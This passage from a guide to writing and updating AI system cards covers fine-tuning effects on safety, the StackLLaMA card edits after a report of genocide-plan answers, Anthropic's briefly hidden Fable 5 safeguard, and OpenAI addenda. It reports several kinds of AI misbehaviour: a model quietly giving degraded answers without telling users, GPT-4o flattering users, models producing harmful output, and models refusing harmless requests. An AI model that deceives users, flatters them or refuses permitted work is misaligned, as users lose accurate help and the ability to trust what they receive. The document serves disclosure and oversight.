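Whisper is a mixed example for the expert view. When OpenAI released the model, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the warning that transcripts could include words nobody had said, and hospitals adopted Whisper-based tools anyway. The AP report got much more attention two years later, and Nabla then published its test. The warning helped once journalists had evidence of harm, because AP could point out that the use went against OpenAI's own advice. But that evidence took an academic study and an investigation, both supported by the Pulitzer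 Center, and by then Nabla's tool had transcribed millions of visits.

Experts also read only a small share of cards. They study new models from leading laboratories closely, but developers of smaller open models report that nobody comments on their limitations sections. Downstream developers may be the only people who read the warnings for those models.

### The cost of length

System cards have grown quickly. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 120 pages a year later, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 in June 2026. Free Systems lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, about two hours' reading at an ordinary speed. Cards for open models tend to be too short instead. Their median length was 238 words in the data for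 *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, or about a minute's reading.

Expert readers have good reason to want long cards. A researcher can't repeat a test from a one-line result, and a developer who cut a card to ten pages would have to choose which failures to leave out. But long cards do the most harm to readers who have to make a decision quickly. Cabrera and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw more detail about how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes.

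*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends that companies first ask what to publish, for whom, and which decisions it should inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure.) For a system card, this probably means keeping the full evidence and adding a page for each main group of readers. A company building a product needs to know which safeguards to add, while a hospital's procurement staff need to know which uses to refuse and what to ask the vendor.

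A good summary can bring a warning in a very long card to public attention within hours. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a 244-page card, *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) highlighted the trend that Anthropic had called "most concerning" in the executive summary. If Anthropic had described the trend only on page 150, far fewer people would have heard about it that day.

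A drafter can test a summary before publishing it by showing it to a few people who might build on the model. After two minutes, the drafter takes the summary away and asks what they would not use the model for and what they would check first. If they can't answer, the warning needs to be shorter, more specific or nearer the top.

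## Correcting the warnings on open models

When developers fine-tune an open model, they have to decide what to do with the warnings on the base model's card. They can quickly copy the warnings or link to them, but readers will then assume that the new model fails in the same ways as the base model, which may be wrong.

Readers who follow a link see later corrections that a copy may not include, but the link has to lead to the right card. Hugging Face's *Librarian Bot* is a program that reads the base model's name from a fine-tuned model's configuration file and proposes adding it to the card's metadata. For one adapted version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the program named a copy of LLaMA under another group's account, so the link would have taken readers to that copy's page instead of Meta's.

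### How fine-tuning changes harmful output

Fine-tuning can make harmful output more or less likely. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared seven public fine-tuned models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. On a 100-point score for handling harmful requests, six scored 1 to 14 points lower than Meta's model and one scored 6 points higher. A smaller group of models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed no drop in average score.

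A model can also get worse on one subject and better on another. CyberXP_Agent, one of the seven, lost 2 points on harmful requests in general but gained 16 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The proportions don't apply to Hugging Face as a whole, because Han and Takahashi favoured models with informative cards and deliberately included some unsafe ones. But a developer who copied Meta's warnings onto all seven cards would have understated some risks and overstated others.

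Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can change how often it gives harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material such as school maths and science questions, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common. By the end, the smallest model was worse than at the start, the two largest were about the same, and the remaining one had improved. A developer who tests an early version and publishes a later one could therefore report the wrong rate of harmful answers.

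Some of the apparent harm came from the grading. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also gave single-letter answers to questions about weapons or crime, and Llama Guard, the automated judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A developer who trusted the score would have warned about dangerous advice when the model was actually producing nonsense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the conclusion could change depending on the questions or the judge used.

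*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of small models and nine languages. Fine-tuning on harmless data with much the same meaning affected safety differently depending on the language of the data and the language of the test. These changes were largely independent of changes in general ability, so even if the new model's benchmark scores look normal, a developer can't assume that the old warnings still hold.

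### What to retest

A developer should retest an inherited warning before presenting it as a fact about the new model. The test should cover:

1. Every fault on the base model's card, starting with those that could do the most harm.
2. Ordinary harmful requests, even if the new training data was harmless.
3. The subjects and languages of the new training data, and any other languages that users will write in.

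The developer should test both models on the same questions, with the same settings and the same judge, using the exact files they plan to publish. They should also read a sample of the answers, which would have exposed the single-letter problem in minutes.

| Result on the new model | What to do with the warning |
|---|---|
| The fault is about as common as before | Keep it and give the new figure |
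| The fault is more or less common, or occurs in different conditions | Rewrite it |
| The fault doesn't occur in a test large enough to find it | Drop it and record the test |
| Nobody has tested for the fault | Keep it, marked as inherited and untested |

Dropping a warning takes the most evidence. If the base model fails on 3% of questions, 100 safe answers in a row from the new model don't show any improvement. 300 in a row do, because they put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1%. Even then, a developer might reasonably keep a milder warning about something as serious as a wrong dose.

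### The StackLLaMA card, edit by edit

StackLLaMA was a Hugging Face demonstration of how to train a language model on human preferences. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, then trained it further to write answers that the sites' users would have rated highly. The finished model's page on the Hugging Face Hub is named llama-7b-se-rl-peft.

The weights didn't change while people corrected the card. Leandro von Werra, one of the developers, uploaded the weights file on April 3, 2023, and the file's history on Hugging Face's *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* (2023) shows no other changes. Any harmful answer found later was therefore possible from the first day. The team's tutorial appeared on April 5, according to *Edward Beeching*, another developer's Hugging Face profile page.

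In the short first card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) warned that the model inherited the limitations and biases of LLaMA and of the Stack Exchange data, that its answers might vary in quality, and that some might be incorrect or misleading. They didn't mention hateful or dangerous answers. The licence was Apache 2.0.

The first recorded proposal to change the card, *Update README.md* (ybelkada, 2023), came on April 5 and added a picture. A more important proposal, *change of license + expanded intended use and limitations* (yjernite, 2023), followed the same day. In it, yjernite, a Hugging Face employee, replaced Apache 2.0 with an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts use, but gave no reason. Younes Belkada merged the edit that day. Anyone who had already downloaded the model had received it under the more permissive Apache licence.

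yjernite also rewrote the text about uses and limitations. The new version advised readers not to use the model in place of human expertise and to check its answers against other sources. It also replaced a vague remark about bias with evidence. In a survey of users of Stack Overflow, the largest source of the data, most respondents were White or European men aged 25 to 34, many of them in the United States. A developer could infer from this whose views the model was likely to reflect.

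Margaret Mitchell, who led the original paper on model cards, then reorganised the card under standard headings. In *Updating to more formal model card*, posted as meg, she listed direct uses, out-of-scope uses and recommendations separately. She also linked to the bias tests and ethical considerations in LLaMA's card. Hugging Face's *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* shows that the file had grown from 2.2 to 6.0 kilobytes since the first version. The card still had no direct warning about harmful answers, and the linked tests of LLaMA couldn't show the effects of the later training.

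The user nlothian then supplied the missing warning in *Updates to Model Card noting issues with generated answers*. nlothian reported that it was "very easy to generate extremely unethical answers", gave plans for genocide as an example, and attached a screenshot. Based on its ID, the comment with the example appears to have been posted on April 13, ten days after the upload. nlothian proposed two new lines for the limitations section, and von Werra thanked them and merged the edit.

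The next edit, *Refocus language on specific harms* by yjernite, replaced both lines. Its stated aim was to "focus the language more directly on affected parties". Another employee, lewtun, merged it, and it was still the latest change to the repository in May 2024.

| nlothian's wording | yjernite's replacement |
|---|---|
| "Contains extremely NSFW data." (NSFW means "not safe for work", usually sexual or violent material) | "May generate language that is hateful or promotes discrimination", with a link to nlothian's example |
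| "Suggested answers maybe illegal, unethical and/or distateful." | May generate language offensive to "direct or indirect users", or to people or groups it mentions |

### Whether the rewrite was better

The replacement for the NSFW line is a clear improvement. The old line described the data, but nlothian had reported a problem with the model's answers. Readers could have concluded that Stack Exchange contained a lot of pornography and looked for a cleaner dataset when they needed a filter. yjernite described the output and linked to an example, so readers could see how bad it was. The new wording also covers people who never use the model, such as members of a group the model insults.

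The second replacement dropped nlothian's warning that answers might be illegal and covers only hateful and offensive language. A developer who read only the final card might add a filter for slurs and insults, which would miss politely worded instructions for poisoning someone. The linked example might alert a careful reader to the problem, but many people won't open it.

yjernite may have considered "illegal" too vague, since laws differ between countries and nlothian hadn't named one. That would be a fair reason to replace the word with something narrower, such as "instructions for violence". It doesn't justify removing the subject altogether.

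Both versions also omit the prompt and how easy it was to get these answers, which was the main point of nlothian's report. Nothing in the discussion indicates that anyone at Hugging Face repeated the test.

The advice in the rest of the card stayed the same. The final version, Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rl-peft*, still lists replacing human expertise as the only out-of-scope use, and still mainly recommends checking answers against other sources. Checking helps when the model gets a physics question wrong, but checking the facts in a plan for genocide would make the plan more dangerous.

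If the team had confirmed the report, it could have combined the best parts of both versions:

> The model can give detailed help with serious violence when asked, and it can write hateful or discriminatory text. A user reported that it was very easy to get such output (see the linked example). We have repeated the example but have not measured how often other harmful requests succeed. Anyone offering the model to the public should use a filter that checks for dangerous instructions as well as offensive language.

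### Handling a user's report

The StackLLaMA edits suggest a procedure that a small team can follow:

1. Reproduce the report. Ask for the exact prompt, the version of the model and the settings, then run the prompt at least 20 times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
2. Find the conditions. Reword the prompt, change the subject and the language, and try it with and without the recommended prompt format. Run it on the base model as well. If the base model gives the same answers, its developer needs to know.
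3. Draft the warning from these results, and change the out-of-scope uses and recommendations to match.
4. Ask someone else to review it. They should compare the old and new wording and ask about anything that has disappeared. The person who made the report is a good choice, since they know what they were trying to say.
5. Merge the edit and reply to the reporter.
6. Keep the history, including the prompt, the answers and the reason for each change.

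A team that can't reproduce a fault shouldn't conclude that the report was false. Even if the model passes all 20 runs, the true failure rate for that prompt could be as high as about 14%. The user may also have used different settings or a compressed copy of the model that behaves a little differently.

Someone other than the writer merged each of the two StackLLaMA warning edits, a check that many projects lack. But the second reviewer seems to have either missed the loss of the word "illegal" or accepted it without comment. A reviewer who reads only the new text will probably find it clear and well written, and would notice the omission only by comparing it with the old text.

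Readers need some warning while the team investigates. Hugging Face merged nlothian's clumsy lines first and improved them afterwards, so anyone who read the card in between at least knew there was a problem. This was better than leaving the report in a discussion until someone had perfected the wording.

The objection to merging first is that anyone can make a report, including a competitor or a prankster. A team can deal with this by stating what it knows so far:

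> A user has reported that the model gives plans for mass violence on request. We are checking this report. Until we finish, we recommend against using the model in a public product without a filter.

Hugging Face's version control handles much of the last step. Its line-by-line view shows which edit last changed each line of the StackLLaMA card. But the card has no date beside the warning, so someone who read it on April 10 and came back in May would have had no quick way to see that anything had changed. One dated line at the top of the limitations section would have solved this.

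### The one-line edit to LLmRa-355M

Many corrections are much simpler. The weights and card for LLmRa-355M, a small conversational model, date from around August 2023, according to Hugging Face's *LLmRa-355M*. The card already had a disclaimer that the training data included NSFW material and that harmless prompts would usually get harmless answers. A separate warning advised against use by minors. Hugging Face's *Update README.md* records an edit that added one sentence to this warning: "It will output X-rated content under certain circumstances."

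"Will" is better than "may" here because it makes clear that the model can do this. But "certain circumstances" gives readers little to act on. The model might write sexual content only when asked, or it might turn an ordinary conversation sexual unprompted. A company building a customer service assistant could perhaps manage the first problem by blocking explicit requests, but the second would be a reason to choose another model. The word "usually" in the disclaimer suggests that the model does sometimes produce sexual content unprompted.

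An afternoon of testing could have settled the question. With invented figures, the author might then have written:

> The model writes sexually explicit text when a user asks for it. It also did so in 6 of 200 conversations that contained only ordinary questions, so its answers need filtering as well as users' messages.

Someone searching the history for changes to safety warnings would get no help from the title "Update README.md", while yjernite's title, "Refocus language on specific harms", explains the purpose of the edit. Still, a hobbyist can make an edit like the one to LLmRa in a minute, without review or discussion, and even a vague addition is more useful than none if the author would never get round to writing a careful one.

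### Reports that get no answer

nlothian made the report while the StackLLaMA team was still working on the card. Later proposals had less luck. In July 2024, Hugging Face listed two proposed changes to the repository that had been open for five months. They involved technical files and may have been mistakes, but a report about harmful answers could have waited just as long.

Requests from Hugging Face's own staff can also go unanswered. In *Update README.md*, an employee, giadap, asked the owner of an image model to add a tag for sensitive content, and the owner merged the change. The same employee made an identical request on another repository, also titled *Update README.md*, which was ready to merge but had no reply from the owner. A colleague, no-mad, cited the company's content policy in a similar request, *Update ReadMe*, which also had no reply.

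Owners could accept these requests with one click. Responding to a report of harmful answers is much harder, because the owner may have to run tests and then admit a fault in public. Owners also move to other projects, and some have probably forgotten the model exists.

Anyone thinking of using an open model should read the open and closed discussions on its page as well as the card, because an unanswered report there may be the only warning of a fault. People who report a fault can help by naming it in the title and including the prompt in the text, so that readers can check it without the owner. If they have published a model based on the faulty one, they can add the warning to their own model's card immediately.

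### Copies that keep the old card

Editing one model card doesn't update the cards on other copies of the model. One of StackLLaMA's developers also uploaded the model separately as *Llama-se-rl-adapter* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023), and that page still has the earliest text, which doesn't warn about hateful or illegal answers. The copy had no downloads in the month on record, so the old card probably did little harm. The team could have corrected the card in a minute or deleted the copy.

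The card for an earlier stage of StackLLaMA's training matters more. *Llama-se-peft* (Beeching, Belkada et al., 2023) describes a version fine-tuned on the same Stack Exchange data, before the final round of training. Its card includes the improved text about uses and the Stack Overflow survey, but neither version of the warning that followed nlothian's report. Nobody seems to have recorded whether this model also writes plans for genocide. The team had good reason to try the same prompt on it, since it shares StackLLaMA's base model and much of its training, and they could have copied the warning across if the answers were similar.

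Other companies' descriptions are harder to correct. PromptLayer's catalogue page for *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* recommends the model for technical questions and repeats the advice to check its answers and not to use it in place of human expertise, but omits the warnings about hateful and offensive language. The advice it kept comes from the sections that Hugging Face hadn't changed after nlothian's report. If Hugging Face had also added a line there, such as "public use without a filter" under out-of-scope uses, PromptLayer might have included it.

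A link to the original gives readers of a copy some protection. Hugging Face hosts a copy of StackLLaMA under another account, and its card still names the original developers and links to their repository, where readers can find the current warnings. Developers can make such links more likely by putting a linked sentence near the top of their card, such as "For the latest warnings, see the original page." People who copy the whole card will then copy the link too.

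After correcting a card, a developer should search the Hub for the model's name and for a distinctive sentence from the old text. They can fix their own copies and related models the same day, and propose the edit to the owners of other copies. The search won't find private copies or products that already include the model, which is a good reason to test before release.

### Warnings that remain after the fault is fixed

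An old warning can also become too strong. Someone who believes it may reject a suitable model or keep an unneeded filter that blocks harmless requests. Developers have little reason to remove the warning, because nobody is likely to blame them for being too cautious.

StackLLaMA doesn't have this problem because its weights haven't changed and its warning is as accurate as before. The problem arises when someone publishes a repaired version. Han and Takahashi tested a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model safer without retraining it. On the models they compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including Meta's version from before instruction training, the add-on raised the safety score by about 8.5 points on average, more than offsetting the average loss of 4.9 points. A warning based on the model without the add-on would probably overstate the risk for someone using the add-on.

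But anyone can detach the add-on, and then the original warning applies again. The repair can also make a model less capable and less willing to answer harmless requests, a trade-off that was sharper on the Qwen models. A developer who removes a warning about dangerous answers might therefore need to add one about unnecessary refusals.

For an open model, limiting an old warning to the affected versions is usually better than deleting it, because people will still have copies of the faulty files. With invented figures, the new text could read: "Version 1 gave detailed help with violence in 14 of 100 tests. Version 2 did so in none of 300. If you downloaded the model before June 2026, replace it." To write this, the developer has to test the new version with the prompts that exposed the fault, so whoever handled the first report needs to have kept them.

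## Updating a card when the model or its safeguards change

A company that hosts its own model can change it overnight, and its customers have no model files to compare, so the card may be their only way to find out. Some laws require developers to keep cards current, but developers mostly choose what form an update takes. The best form depends on what prompted the update.

| What happened | Form of the update | What to include |
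|---|---|---|
| The card has an error | Correct the text and add a changelog entry | The old and new wording |
| Someone learns something new about an unchanged model | Add a dated passage, or an addendum if there is a lot to report | How they found it, and that the model hasn't changed |
| A safeguard changes but the model doesn't | Rewrite the passage and add a changelog entry | The date of the change and the old description |
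| The model changes | Publish an addendum for a small update, or a new card | Results for both versions on the same tests |

When a figure on a card changes, readers need to know whether the model changed or only the evidence did, because the figure alone doesn't show which. Suppose the listed rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 3%. If an update made the model worse, answers from before the update are as safe as the card first indicated. If the developer ran a better test on the same model, the rate was 3% all along, and people who relied on earlier answers may need to check them.

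OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a good example of an update that adds new evidence. OpenAI published the card on July 9 and later inserted a passage about GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks on other models. The passage begins "Added August 3, 2026", so someone who read the card in July can search for the new material.

When a model changes, some of its warnings may need to be strengthened and others relaxed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often. A company that still relied on its notes about Sonnet 4.6 would worry too much about the model complying with malicious requests and too little about it refusing harmless ones. An addendum is enough if most of the old warnings still hold, but the developer should write a new card if readers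 would have to combine more than two documents to work out the current warnings.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable, the public version, had extra safeguards. When a request touched on restricted work in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answered it and the user saw a notice. Another covered work on building leading language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. According to the original passage, which Willison copied on June 10, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

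Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It said it might do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

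Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests each, the safeguard could have affected close to a third of their traffic. They probably sent far more than average, so the true share was likely lower. An AI company reading the card needed to know the share for companies like itself, but Anthropic didn't give it.

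The safeguard was also easy to miss. The executive summary mentions restrictions on biology and cybersecurity but not on AI development, so readers had to find the passage in the body of a 319-page document. Jonathon Ready found it, and Willison brought it to a wider audience the next day. Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that critics felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't.

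A warning about a hidden safeguard is also unusually hard to act on. An engineer who got a poor answer about chip design couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer. The engineer could check every answer or use another model, but couldn't check only the affected answers.

Anthropic changed course on June 10, the day after publication, keeping the restriction but making it visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." A spokesperson told Fortune that, starting that week, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests.

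This answered only some of the critics. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to who could use the best model, which a clearer warning can't settle. According to a June 11 report in Fortune (2026), he argued that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading laboratory should stop using its own top model for frontier AI research and let everyone else have it.

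Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the hidden safeguard in the card, because outsiders would have struggled to prove it existed from the model's answers alone. The disclosure led to a correction within two days, far sooner than the warnings about Whisper led to any change in hospitals.

### The edits of June 11 and June 25

Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and listed the edits in a changelog at the front. Four of them concerned the safeguard:

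| Edit | What it means for readers |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the description in Section 1.5 | They learn how the visible safeguard works |
| Removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard | They can no longer see what Anthropic had written on this |
| Removed the word "further" from a passage on risk | They can see that this safeguard is now the same in kind as Fable's others |
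| Marked the welfare concerns in Section 7.6 as being about the earlier safeguard | They can still find some information about it |

The new Section 1.5 is much more useful to downstream developers, who now know to plan for blocked requests and how to recognise one. On Anthropic's website and apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers a flagged request, and the user sees which model answered. On the main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason in a fixed category. Developers can write their own code to retry the request or have another model answer automatically.

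Anthropic also admits in this section that it favoured broad coverage to launch Fable sooner, and says it will work on making the detection more precise. A developer can infer that the safeguards will catch some harmless requests.

The footnote is a harder case. It was in a section on the risk that a Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers, and a safeguard that quietly weakened the model's help with AI research was plainly relevant to that risk. Anthropic removed the footnote as "no longer relevant", which is true of the current product. But the footnote is still relevant to someone studying how Fable behaved in its first days, and Anthropic could have kept it with a date.

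Anthropic handled Section 7.6 better. This section is part of the model welfare assessment, which considers whether the model might have interests that matter. The concerns recorded there were about the hidden safeguard, so rewriting them to fit the visible one would have made the record false. Anthropic kept them and noted which version they referred to.

On June 25, Anthropic corrected the executive summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match Section 2.4. Alignment risk is the danger of serious harm from a model acting against people's intentions. The error had stood for 16 days, during which anyone quoting the summary's rating would have overstated Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

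An outside archive's copy of the June 11 version suggests that the June 25 correction fixed an inconsistency and did not soften Anthropic's judgement. In that copy, Anthropic (2026) gives the risk as "low" in the summary but already calls it "very low" in Section 2.1.2.1. The correction changed the summary to match the body.

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Fable 5's "very low" rating as a starting point for assessing the new model. In the card for Fable 5.1, it then raised the rating to "low rather than very low", because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone who had noted "low" from the June summary and saw "low" again in September would think nothing had changed, even though Anthropic had become more worried.

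### What a reader of the latest version would miss

Someone who has only the June 25 version can learn from the changelog that Anthropic replaced an "initial version" of the safeguard, but not that the first version was hidden, which was one of the critics' main objections. The changelog links to a post by Anthropic's developer account on the social network X, but readers shouldn't need another company's website to understand an edit. The new Section 1.5 also omits the three methods and both estimates of how many requests and organisations the safeguard would affect.

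The missing history would have a practical use. Suppose an engineer used Fable 5 on June 10 to compare two designs for a training system and got a poor analysis of one of them, possibly because of the hidden safeguard. The engineer couldn't learn of that possibility from the latest version of the card, or tell when it ended, because the changelog gives the date of the edit but not when the safeguard changed.

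Anthropic could have covered this in a short entry:

> June 11, 2026: Fable 5 no longer gives weaker answers without notice when asked about building leading AI models. We estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In our apps, an Opus model now answers these requests, and the user sees a notice. On the API, we block the request and give a reason. If you used Fable 5 for such work between June 9 and this change, we recommend rechecking the results. We kept the old text in an appendix.

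The changelog also omits a much larger change, Anthropic's suspension of access to both models on June 12 after a US government export-control directive. The company Bike4Mind noted the suspension beside *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, its own record of the card. Anthropic announced the suspension on its launch page but didn't mention it in the card when it edited the card on June 25, though one dated line would have been enough. The card's introduction still described Fable 5 as "being released for general access".

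A card can also become outdated when a different model changes. Anthropic wrote in Section 1.5 that Fable 5's restricted requests would go to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. The summary also reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over the restricted ones. Once Opus 5 came out in July, the rule would still have been correct, but it would have sent those requests to Opus 5, and the comparison would no longer have described what users got. When one model depends on another, the developer should check both cards whenever either model changes.

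### Serious edits among the minor ones

The changelog listed the most important edits of June 11 last. They came after an acknowledgement of an outside group's help, a switch to American spelling, and "Minor formatting corrections and standardization", so a busy reader could easily have stopped before reaching them.

Some of the short entries also matter more than they seem to:

- Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections. Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks, so the wrong name could mislead someone about which product had earned a score.
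- It corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best in a simulated business from "max effort" to "high effort". A customer who believed the first version might have paid for extra computing that made the results worse.
- On June 25, it admitted describing a change to the grading of one test that it hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores. The scores stayed the same, but anyone who tried to reproduce them from the old description would have used the wrong method.

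The entry about effort is a good example because it gives both the old and new wording. Another entry records only "a minor error in our description" of a chart, so readers can't judge whether the error was minor.

Anthropic's earlier changelog for Claude Mythos Preview also mixed important and minor corrections, listing the removal of a misattributed quotation alongside smaller fixes. Removing the quotation mattered more than fixing a broken link would, because the quotation could have changed what readers believed about the model's character.

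A developer could divide the changelog into two parts. The first would list every edit that might change what a reader does or believes, with the old and new wording. The second could cover changes to spelling, formatting and links in one line. When it isn't clear where an edit belongs, the first part is safer, since an unnecessary entry takes only a few seconds to read.

### How OpenAI labels its updates

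OpenAI more often publishes a separate document, such as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said in the original card that it was still working on better tests for conversations with people in mental or emotional distress. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it published the addendum on October 27.

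OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3 versions of the model, using tests covering mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot and resistance to attempts to get around its rules. Both versions were called GPT-5 Instant, so readers needed the dates to tell them apart. The addendum also followed up on a gap that the first card had disclosed, which makes future disclosures of this kind more believable.

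OpenAI published the addendum late, 24 days after people began using the updated model. It reports that the update made the model safer, with 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. If the update had made some answers worse, users would have gone more than three weeks without published results showing this. A developer should publish the comparison on the day of the update, even if the full addendum has to wait.

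OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covers the GPT-5.2 family of models, released in December 2025. OpenAI describes its approach to safety as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants to know the safeguards has to consult up to three documents and work out what changed.

In 2026, OpenAI continued to use several labels for these documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has the month of the update in its title and its own sections on harmful requests, users under 18, false statements and deception. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplements the GPT-6 Astra card but covers a model with a different name, GPT-6.1 Terra.

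| Date | OpenAI's label | What the document covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2025 | Addendum | A new version of GPT-5 Instant, with the same name |
| December 11, 2025 | Update | The GPT-5.2 family |
| August 6, 2026 | Updates | New versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, with the same names |
| October 7, 2026 | Update | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| October 26, 2026 | Addendum | GPT-6.1 Terra |

The label alone doesn't tell readers whether the model is new or slightly revised, or whether the earlier card still applies. The opening sentence should state both facts and name the models that the document leaves out. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, but a reader who knew that GPT-5.4 had a card could easily have assumed that it covered both.

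### When two versions have the same name

The August 2026 supplement for GPT-5.6 covers a confusing case in which two versions of the Sol and Luna models were in use at once. ChatGPT users got new versions, while users of the coding tool Codex or ChatGPT Work kept the July ones. OpenAI wrote that the updates "do not replace" the earlier models, and it added the month to each model's name so that readers could tell them apart.

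The results show why the month matters. The table below gives the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules, converted from scores in its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the PDF of the same supplement. The self-harm results come from long conversations with a simulated user, and the gore results come from conversations that represent difficult examples from real use.

| Version | Self-harm | Gore |
|---|---|---|
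| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 16.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% | 23.5% |

OpenAI deliberately made these tests hard and ran them without its other safeguards, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing versions. On self-harm, the original GPT-5.5 Instant failed nearly five times as often as the June version with the same name. An undated warning about "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore have been badly wrong for one of the two versions.

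The August model did three times as badly as the June one on self-harm, which OpenAI reported as a statistically significant decline. OpenAI also reported no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. This is a good way to handle conflicting evidence, because readers get both results and know that the question is open. But the introduction doesn't mention the decline. OpenAI should also add a dated passage when it finds the explanation.

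Readers also can't safely compare a figure from an old card with one from a new card. OpenAI warns that its rules, test questions and automated graders change. It also retests older models in their latest versions, so a newer card may give a different score for the same model name. Developers can solve this by running both versions on the current test and printing the results side by side, as OpenAI did here.

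For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tried to forecast how the update would affect real conversations. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, whose users had allowed this, and had the new model rewrite the final answer. An automated grader then looked for content that broke OpenAI's rules. The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of unacceptable answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was large enough to distinguish from chance.

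These forecasts are much closer to what a customer will experience than results from deliberately difficult prompts. But OpenAI's standard for counting a change as real was lenient. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each comparison and did not adjust for making several comparisons, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also could not check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card against what later happened, because its method had changed. That check would have been the best evidence that the method works.

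### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in late April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what went wrong in posts on its website.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for its models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI explained there that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", while it would update the hub from time to time. The GPT-4o card, which dates from August 2024, is therefore a poor place to look for a warning about the April version.

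Keeping the card as a record of the launch prevents anyone from later changing it to make the original tests look better. But someone who opens the card a year later may take it as a description of the current model. A hub with current test results only partly solves this problem, because people examining a conversation from last April need to know about the version that produced it. The hub would have to keep old results with dates, and the card would have to link to them.

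A short addendum would have suited the GPT-4o case:

> In late April 2025, ChatGPT used a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily, even when they were wrong. We withdrew it within days. The test results in the original card do not apply to that version. If you relied on its advice during this period, we recommend checking it with another source.

A fault in GPT-4o that lasted only a few days still belongs in the permanent record, because the number of people affected matters more than the number of days, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Researchers who collected answers from GPT-4o that week would also need to know about the fault.

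OpenAI has since started to revise cards after launch too. The GPT-5.6 card has a change log and the dated passage about GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists a change log as its first section.

### After a fix: 4 harmful answers in 400

The invented company's chat model gave 12 unsafe answers to 400 questions about medicines. The company retrains the model and repeats the test, and this time the pharmacist marks 4 answers as unsafe, or 1.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 2.5%.

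The result supports keeping the warning with a lower figure. A pharmacy chain that gets 10,000 similar questions a month could still expect about 100 unsafe answers, and possibly as many as 250. Parents still need the warning, because if 3 of the 4 unsafe answers were among the 100 about children, the rate for children would be 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 8%.

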